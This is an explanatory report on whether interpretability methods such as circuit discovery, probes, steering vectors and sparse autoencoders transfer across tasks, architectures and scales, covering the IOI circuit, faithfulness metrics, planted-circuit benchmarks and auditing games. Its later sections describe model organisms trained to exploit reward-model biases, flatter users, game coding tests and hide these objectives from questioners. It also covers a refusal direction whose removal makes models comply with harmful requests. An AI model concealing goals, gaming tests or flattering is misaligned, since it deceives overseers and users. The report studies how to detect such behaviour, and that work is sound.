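# Testing whether interpretability methods transfer across tasks, architectures and scales

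## What does it mean for an interpretability method to work in a new setting?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A network's calculations depend on weights that are learned in training rather than written by a programmer, so its source code doesn't explain why it produced a particular output. Researchers have developed methods that partly explain this. Some score the words that influenced an answer, while others look for properties recorded in the network's internal numbers or identify the components that carry out a task. Researchers first tested most of these methods on a few simple tasks in small language models. People now want to use them on other tasks, on models hundreds of times larger, and on networks with different architectures. Whether the methods still give correct answers in these settings has to be tested, and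 failures can be hard to notice because a method can keep producing clear results after they stop being correct.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation layer by layer. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each token position is the residual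 stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and all layers take their input from it and add their output to it.

An attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to them), transforms the vectors there, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

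Activations are all the numbers the network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and about 117 million weights.

### Five families of method

Input attribution scores each input token by its influence on the output. One version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the token's vector changes. Another deletes the token and measures how much the probability of the answer falls.

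A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) apply this method to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get a "refusal direction". Adding this direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

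A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then describe each item, usually after looking at the texts on which it is active.

Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task, called a circuit. Most methods disable parts of the model, or estimate the effect of disabling them, and keep the parts that matter for the task.

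### A worked case: "John gave a drink to"

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. This logit difference is the usual measure of performance on IOI.

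A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. Induction Heads, fed by Previous Token Heads, supply the duplication signal by a second route. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct name less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why.

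The researchers did not expect the remaining class, the Backup Name Mover Heads. When they disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over the copying.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation disables a component by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, which are not necessarily neutral because later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a reference set of inputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a head is producing a name but removes which name it is. Resample ablation uses the activation from one chosen contrasting input, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary gave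 a drink to", where the right answer is "John". This is activation patching in the strict sense, although some authors also use that term for zero and mean ablation.

Ablation gives a way to score a circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's performance survives. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as

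f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

Here m is performance on the task, C is the circuit, N is the full model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's performance.

Suppose the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the fully ablated model and 3.3 in the circuit alone. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The plain ratio 3.3 / 4.0 is slightly higher because it includes the 0.5 logits that remain when the whole model is ablated. If the circuit leaves out the heads that lower the "Mary" logit, and its difference rises to 4.7, then f = 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. If a circuit instead puts "John" ahead by 0.9, then f = −1.4 / 3.5 = −0.4. The score can therefore be above 1 or below 0, and any score other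 than 1 indicates a mismatch with the model.

Wang and colleagues reported that their own circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, without subtracting an empty-model term. That figure depends a good deal on the measurement procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small changes in procedure. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match it on many individual prompts.

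According to Miller and colleagues, results vary between procedures because each kind of ablation deletes different information, so the circuit has to perform a different task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply even the information that some name comes next, which mean ablation leaves in place. A faithfulness of 0.9 in one model and 0.6 in another is therefore hard to interpret unless the ablation and the contrasting inputs match.

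High faithfulness, even when carefully measured, shows only that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under a given ablation. Other components may still be involved. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it reproduced the full model's performance about as well as their 26-head circuit did. They also looked for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and an optimised search found some that left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

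### Method transfer, finding transfer and tool reuse

Suppose someone claims that the IOI analysis "generalises" to Pythia, a suite of open models that share a design and training data and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They could mean method transfer, where the techniques of Wang and colleagues, applied afresh to Pythia, again give a correct account of what the model does. They could mean finding transfer, where Pythia contains the same mechanism as GPT-2 small. Or they could mean tool reuse, where a fitted object, such as a trained probe, a steering vector or the list of 26 heads, still works when applied unchanged. Papers often don't distinguish these claims, although evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

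In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads do much the same work in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters as in GPT-2 small. This finding transfers, but the list of heads from GPT-2 small can't be reused as a tool in Pythia. As Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of some layer to do the same job in two models. Such a list can also go out of date as a single model trains. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head began name-moving after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task with other heads.

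The same study shows how a method can carry over where part of the finding does not. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of names already present in the text, and on IOI they do harm, because they push down the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia such heads push down the wrong name and help. They also found no Duplicate Token Heads in the circuit of the 160-million-parameter model, although the larger models have them. If these reports are right, the method did its job by reporting a difference, and a method that returned the GPT-2 circuit unaltered would have failed. Agreement with an earlier finding is thus weak evidence that a method has transferred. (Nobody has independent knowledge of what Pythia computes, so the "if" has to stay. The support comes from further ablation experiments on the same models.)

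Refusal directions show method transfer without dependable tool reuse: the method for finding them works across many models, but a direction found in one model may not work in another. Armstrong and colleagues computed a new direction for each of 11 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In 10 of them, adding the model's own direction to its activations made it refuse at least half of a set of harmless prompts. Moving a direction between models is harder because their activation vectors generally differ in length and in what each entry stands for. The direction has to be translated, which makes this a looser form of tool reuse than applying a probe to new text. Armstrong and colleagues did this with a linear map, fitted for each pair of models on prompts run through both, and the result depended on which prompts they used. With a map fitted only on school mathematics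 problems, the translated direction had 2% of the effect of the target model's own direction. With a map fitted on ordinary questions it had 54%, and adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to those questions raised this to 102%. Reuse can also fail within one model, as when probes for harmful prompts collapse on new data.

Which of the three matters depends on the use. A company that monitors its chatbot with a trained probe relies on tool reuse whenever users start writing about something new. An auditor with an unfamiliar model needs only method transfer.

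### Tasks, architectures and scales

A setting can be new in its task or data, in the architecture of the network, or in scale.

Changing the data can be as simple as adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues added a remark about Mary's day between the two halves of the IOI prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then predicted the wrong name over the right one 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the original prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behavior that the published account of the circuit does not cover.

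A finding about one architecture can refer to parts that another architecture lacks. Mamba and RWKV are language models that carry information forward in a running state and have no transformer-style attention heads, so a circuit described as a set of heads has no direct counterpart in them. Methods can sometimes transfer with modifications. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have adapted techniques such as steering vectors and circuit analysis to these models and to vision-language models, with varying success.

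There is less evidence for larger models because circuit discovery takes a lot of compute. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that most of this work has been done on models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer. Even a small increase in size can change the results. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

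Real comparisons often change several things at once. A recent Llama model differs from GPT-2 small in size, training data and many details of design, so if a method works on GPT-2 small but fails on the Llama model, any of these differences could be the cause. The Pythia suite is useful for testing the effect of size because its models differ in little else.

### Silent failure

Some failures are easy to see from reading a few responses. In Gemma-2-27B, one of the models Armstrong and colleagues tested, removing the model's own refusal direction stopped the refusals but also made every response repetitive.

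A silent failure is a wrong answer with no visible sign of error. The backup heads in the IOI circuit could easily have caused one. A researcher who disabled the three Name Mover Heads and relied only on this test would have seen a believable 5% drop and concluded that these heads hardly matter. Wang and colleagues avoided the mistake because they already had other evidence about the Name Mover Heads, including a test in which those heads copied the name they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

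That kind of protection is often missing, since most methods return an answer whether or not there is anything to find. An attribution method gives every token a score, and a circuit search with a fixed size limit returns a circuit. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, cites earlier findings that SAEs and saliency maps (attribution scores drawn over an image) give plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further cases, including circuit-style explanations of random networks. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), two methods of explaining language models looked sound under standard tools, and only added control tests showed that their premises didn't hold. If a method's explanations look equally good with and without a learned mechanism, how good they look is not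 evidence that the mechanism exists.

Checking a method's answer directly requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the model computes. People mostly turn to interpretability because they lack that knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore checked explanations indirectly, by testing whether a tool's output helped an AI agent predict how an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that had helped investigators uncover deliberately implanted behaviours did not improve the agent's predictions for behaviours that had arisen naturally.

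How easily we can detect a method's failure in a new setting depends on what the method produces. We can partly test a steering vector by checking whether it changes the model's behaviour. A probe can be scored again on any newly labelled data. We can compute a circuit's faithfulness in any model, but a score computed on the prompts used to find the circuit cannot show whether the circuit fails on other prompts.

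## How can a method be scored against a circuit that is known in advance?

Researchers can check a circuit-discovery method by running it on a model whose circuit they planted themselves. The method returns a set of connections between components, and they count how many belong to the planted circuit. The two main ways to plant a circuit are to compile a program directly into a model's weights and to train a network under a penalty that pushes it to follow the program. We understand compiled weights completely, but they look nothing like the weights of ordinary models. Training produces more ordinary-looking weights that we understand less completely.

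### Writing the weights from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that turns short programs into working transformers. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations match what a transformer's blocks can do. An elementwise operation changes each position in a text separately, as an MLP does. Two operations, select and aggregate, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select marks which positions each position should read, and aggregate averages a value over those positions.

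The program frac_prevs computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", is_x has the values 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position read itself and everything before it, so the averages in the third line are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

To compile this, Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce. It then turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts, and places these in layers so that each result is computed before it is used. Finally, it reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and writes the weight matrices. For frac_prevs, the result has two layers and a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve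 encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. The MLP in the first layer computes is_x, and an attention head in the second layer computes the average. The other two blocks do nothing and exist only because a transformer alternates attention and MLP blocks.

These models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, no two variables share a dimension, and they lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that typical transformers apply before each block. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 RASP programs with their compiled models, which they recommend using to test methods but not to develop them. They reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, but that the reverse doesn't follow. On this view, failure on a compiled model is strong evidence against a method, while success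 is only weak evidence for it.

### Training a circuit into a network

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a program and an untrained transformer. The researchers first choose which component of the transformer should carry out each step of the program. They then apply activation patching to both by running each on a base input and replacing the value of one step with its value on a second input, called the source. They train the transformer until its patched output matches the program's.

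Take frac_prevs with the base "a b c" and the source "x x c". The program's normal output on the base is 0, 0, 0. If is_x takes its values from the source, which are 1, 1, 0, the output becomes 1, 1, 2/3. The transformer has to produce the same three numbers when the MLP assigned to is_x takes its activation from the source. Written as a loss to minimise over many pairs of inputs, this is

L(IIT) = Σ Loss( I(H, b, s, V), I(T, b, s, Π(V)) )

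Here H is the program, T is the transformer, b and s are the base and source inputs, V is a step of the program, and Π(V) is the set of components assigned to it. I(M, b, s, V) is the output of M on b when V takes its value from s.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, pointed out a gap in this procedure. IIT only replaces components that have been assigned a step, so the others remain free to affect the output. In their example, the program computes 3x + 2 and the network has three components, of which only the first is meant to be in the circuit. The first component computes 3x + 2, the second adds x and the third subtracts x. For x = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. The IIT check also passes, because if the first component takes its activation from x = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program requires. But if only the second component takes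 its activation from x = 4, the output is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. A discovery method that reported the second component as important would therefore be right about the network but score lower against the planted circuit.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues propose instead, adds a loss for exactly this case:

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y(b), I(T, b, s, W) )

W is a component outside the intended circuit, and y(b) is the correct answer for the base input. In the example, this loss penalises an output of 8 because the correct answer for x = 1 is still 5. Another loss keeps the model's answers correct without interventions.

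The strict version also has gaps. A component outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output, and nothing constrains it on inputs unlike those in training. Training for the first 16 models replaced only one outside component at a time, so two that compensate for each other, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for the Name Mover Heads, could go unpenalized. Gupta and colleagues later replaced a random half of the outside components together to discourage this, but the scores in their paper come from the first 16 models.

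### Do the planted circuits hold?

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models. Gupta and colleagues report training 85 on compiled RASP programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit, though later users count 84 and two. The tasks are small, such as removing repeated tokens or checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. Each transformer has more attention heads than its program needs, up to four per layer, so that some heads are outside the circuit and a method can wrongly include them.

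Gupta and colleagues verified the circuits by resample-ablating each component in turn and counting how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main models, ablating any circuit component changed the output almost every time. Components outside a circuit changed it at most 9% of the time when ablated, and most never did. In models trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects. Mean ablation gave similar results to resample ablation.

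Zero ablation sets a component to zero. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, doing this to the typical component outside the planted circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The usual test of faithfulness is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once. In the trained version of frac_prevs, mean ablation of all the outside components left no answers within 0.05 of the correct fraction. Only 29% were within 0.1, and 84% within 0.25, which is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Even a model that copies its input kept only 63% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many ablations at once push the activations outside their normal range. If so, a researcher who found the correct circuit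 for frac_prevs and tested it this way would probably have rejected it.

The SIIT-trained models are clearly more realistic than Tracr's. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's weight distribution with that of a transformer trained only to give right answers, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The Tracr model scored 6.87 and the SIIT model 0.16. They also ran one discovery method on all three kinds of model, ablated what it rejected at a range of thresholds, and compared the resulting accuracies. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinarily trained model's accuracies was 0.57 for Tracr and 0.80 for SIIT.

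These comparisons are with small models trained on the same toy tasks, but the comparison with a language model comes out differently. In the planted IOI model, ablating the median circuit component changed the output 99% of the time, and ablating any component outside the circuit changed it at most 0.1% of the time. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same check on GPT-2 small, ablating components in the published IOI circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside. (They left out the first MLP, which has a very large effect but which Wang and colleagues did not study.) The natural circuit is spread out and highly redundant, without the planted circuit's sharp boundary. This gives some support to the worry, reported in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), that results on synthetic benchmarks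 may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

### How the discovery methods search

The methods scored on these models treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. The user supplies pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, such as IOI sentences with different names.

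ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays ablated, and ACDC tests the next edge on the graph that remains. This takes at least one run of the model per edge, which adds up to a lot of compute in large models.

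Subnetwork probing attaches an adjustable mask to every component and trains the masks by gradient descent. The training objective rewards both matching the full model's output and switching components off. An edgewise version masks the edges between components instead.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what ACDC measures. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its score for an edge from component u to component v as

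s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

To score the edge from u to v, EAP multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations of u by the gradient of the task measure L with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. It gets scores for all edges from a single forward and backward pass.

The estimate is wrong when the slope at the clean prompt differs from the average slope between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the task measure rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and is flat after that. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching would lower the measure by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 3 × 0 = 0. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values. Here the slope is 1 for a third of the way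 and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the effect of patching. EAP-IG needs a separate gradient calculation at each point.

### The first scores

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and the two kinds of subnetwork probing) on their 16 main models. They measured AUROC over edges, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

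ACDC and EAP-IG scored best, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.10). ACDC clearly beat node-based subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on hand-found circuits had not shown which was better. Gupta and colleagues also report that ACDC beat edgewise subnetwork probing, but the evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.028 in one of ten pairwise comparisons, and a random ACDC score was higher than a random edgewise score only about 54% of the time.

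EAP did much worse than the other methods. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had kept training until the models passed every check perfectly. EAP's low score may therefore reflect how the circuits were planted more than how EAP does on ordinary models. This also weakens the claim that a method which fails on easy planted models will fail on real ones too, because a planted model can be harder than a natural one in some respect. Gupta and colleagues make that claim for InterpBench, and Thurnherr and Scheurer make it for compiled models.

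### Which edges are the true ones?

Even in a compiled model, where every weight has a known purpose, it isn't obvious which edges make up the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with the frac_prevs model. The attention head that computes the average needs both is_x, which it gets from the MLP, and the position of each token, which it gets directly from the input. It is unclear whether the direct edge from the input to the head belongs to the circuit.

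Zero ablation of the edge changes the output because it removes the position information that the head uses to identify earlier tokens. Resample ablation leaves the output the same because the third token is in third place in every prompt, so the replacement value carries the same position information as the original.

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, they tested three discovery methods on this model and on another that reverses a sequence. Their answer key contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with edge-based versions of all three methods and an answer key based on resample ablation. Every method then recovered both circuits perfectly, and changing the key alone was enough to produce this result.

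In a Tracr model, the program and the weights are known, but the list of circuit edges depends on what one counts as part of the task. For example, the edge from the input belongs in the circuit only if working out a token's position is treated as part of computing the fraction, rather than being taken for granted. A ground-truth list of edges is correct only for a particular kind of ablation and set of inputs, so a fair test has to use the same ablation and inputs for the method as for the ground truth.

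InterpBench's circuits are known in advance in an even weaker sense. They are training targets, which the models match closely under resample ablation on inputs like those in training. They also specify only whole attention heads. A head has separate inputs for deciding where to attend and what to copy, and SIIT doesn't control which of these carries the signal. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge the separate inputs before scoring, so a method gets full credit for the right head even if it names the wrong input.

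### Newer tests on planted circuits

Several groups have since used planted circuits. For example, the 2025 benchmark MIB includes a planted IOI model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test for this report. It reran the five methods on 16 planted models, chosen so that no two had closely related programs or circuits.

This selection matters because InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of its models had the same circuit as one of eight others. The circuits are also tiny. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) counted 163 components in 84 of them, about two per circuit, and some have only one. New models are also hard to train. When Tan and colleagues applied the strict training procedure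 to 30 more programs from TracrBench, 21 of the resulting models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The benchmark can only contain mechanisms that networks learn under this kind of training, and we don't know whether those are representative.

The ranking of the methods depended on how Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC. EAP-IG had the highest median when they compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every possible threshold. The table gives their results for the calculation that used every threshold, alongside two other measures.

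| Method | AUROC over edges (median) | True edges found by a circuit no larger than the true one (median) | Faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 56% | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 59% | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 47% | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 36% | 0.861 |

The best methods still missed around 40% of the true edges when they had to return a circuit of the right size, despite their excellent AUROC figures. A high AUROC is compatible with this many misses because circuits are sparse. In the median case, only 5.7% of edges belonged to the circuit. In a model with 260 edges, of which 15 are true, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an average true edge ranks below 5% of the 245 false ones, or about 12 edges. Half the edges in a shortlist of 15 can then easily be false. The middle column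 of the table is more relevant to someone who wants to read and understand a circuit, because they work from the shortlist.

A method can score high on faithfulness and still miss much of the true circuit. Edgewise subnetwork probing had nearly the highest faithfulness of the five methods but found fewer than half of the true edges, while EAP found the most true edges and had the lowest faithfulness. In an ordinary model, faithfulness is often the only score available, and a researcher using it to choose between these two methods would have picked the wrong one.

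EAP was by far the worst method in the 2024 study, but on Tan and colleagues' models it had a higher AUROC than either kind of subnetwork probing. The two studies used different models and different rules for turning edge scores into circuits, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a ranking from one set of 16 small models deserves little confidence.

Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to use planted circuits in a new way, as training data. They trained a network on 25 planted models with their answer keys, then applied it unchanged to the other 16, which is a case of tool reuse across models. The network's median AUROC was 0.946 with circuits compared at the ten fixed sizes, but at the true circuit size it found only 46% of the true edges, fewer than ACDC or either version of EAP. They haven't tried it on an ordinary language model.

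Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, a method that doesn't intervene on the model. It records activations and uses sparse regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. Yin and colleagues found it much faster than EAP and EAP-IG and about as accurate, measured by the number of edges by which each method's circuit differed from the planted one. This is useful for anyone who already relies on those two methods, but matching them is a modest standard because they miss many true edges.

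Khan and colleagues used the planted models to test a later step, explaining what each component does once the circuit is known. They gave AI agents the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and let them run experiments on the model. Planted circuits are useful for this test because an agent asked about a famous circuit such as IOI might recall the published answer. The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Written descriptions of the components were less accurate, with the best agent scoring 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started from a reasonable hypothesis but later designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed to run.

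Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model, where the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. Here, "correctly" means in agreement with other researchers' analysis of the circuit, which was the only answer key available.

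## Do results on models with planted behaviours hold for ordinary models?

Planted circuits exist only in small models. For larger ones, researchers use a weaker kind of ground truth. They train a language model to behave in some unusual way, then see whether an investigator who hasn't been told the behaviour can identify it. Such a model is called a model organism. The researchers know what they trained the model to do but not which components do it. They can therefore use a model organism to test whether a method leads people to the right description of a behaviour, but not whether a circuit has the right edges.

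### A hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model being audited, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training). These include a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reason for doing so. To win, an investigator has to find the common cause of the odd habits, which is that the model has learned about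 the supposed biases and exploits them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams tried to find a model's planted behaviour without being told what it was, and three succeeded. Because a team can do this only once, later researchers replaced the people with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could find the behaviour with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted to the model's own training data, but failed with one fitted to data that left out the invented documents. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the behaviour, and an auditor might not have such an SAE for an unfamiliar model.

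Two other techniques failed on a rebuilt version of the organism. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents with a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a simpler training procedure. In the original game, making the model write the user's next message exposed the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a text about "the assistant" exposed them in 11.4%. In the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero once it had learned to resist questioning. An SAE looked more promising, because one of its features was active where the model acted on a bias, even though nobody had trained the SAE on the invented documents. But the same feature responded to chemistry and technology in the original Llama model, and the researchers didn't test whether an investigator would have recognised its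 significance.

### Fourteen behaviours, trained in four ways

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by two methods. Transcript distillation trains the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. After this training, the model behaves the same way when told that it is PRISM-4.

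Models trained by either method often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to keep the secret, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates conversations with the confession edited out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and the resulting models confessed less often.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It ends each run by listing ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every combination of target and tool. The rule is lenient, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report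 a hidden behaviour in a normal model.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use a second model to write many varied prompts or openings for the target to continue, and don't use the target's internals. Tools that read or change activations did worse. Steering the target towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have.

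Interpretability tools did help in some cases, which the average obscures. One organism expresses scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In the version trained on documents and then with SFT, the chat-only agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. It did slightly better with one of the prompting tools, succeeding in 15.

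The agent caused some of the failures. On a model that writes code to pass specific tests without solving the problem, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw these features but kept asking general coding questions. A success rate on AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the agent together, and a better agent might get more from the same tool.

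The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, the five activation-based tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on transcripts and then with SFT, they made almost no difference. On KTO models, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points after document training and 3.8 after transcript training. In the hardest group, which combined transcripts with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Researchers who had tested only the first group would have concluded that activation-based tools help.

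### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

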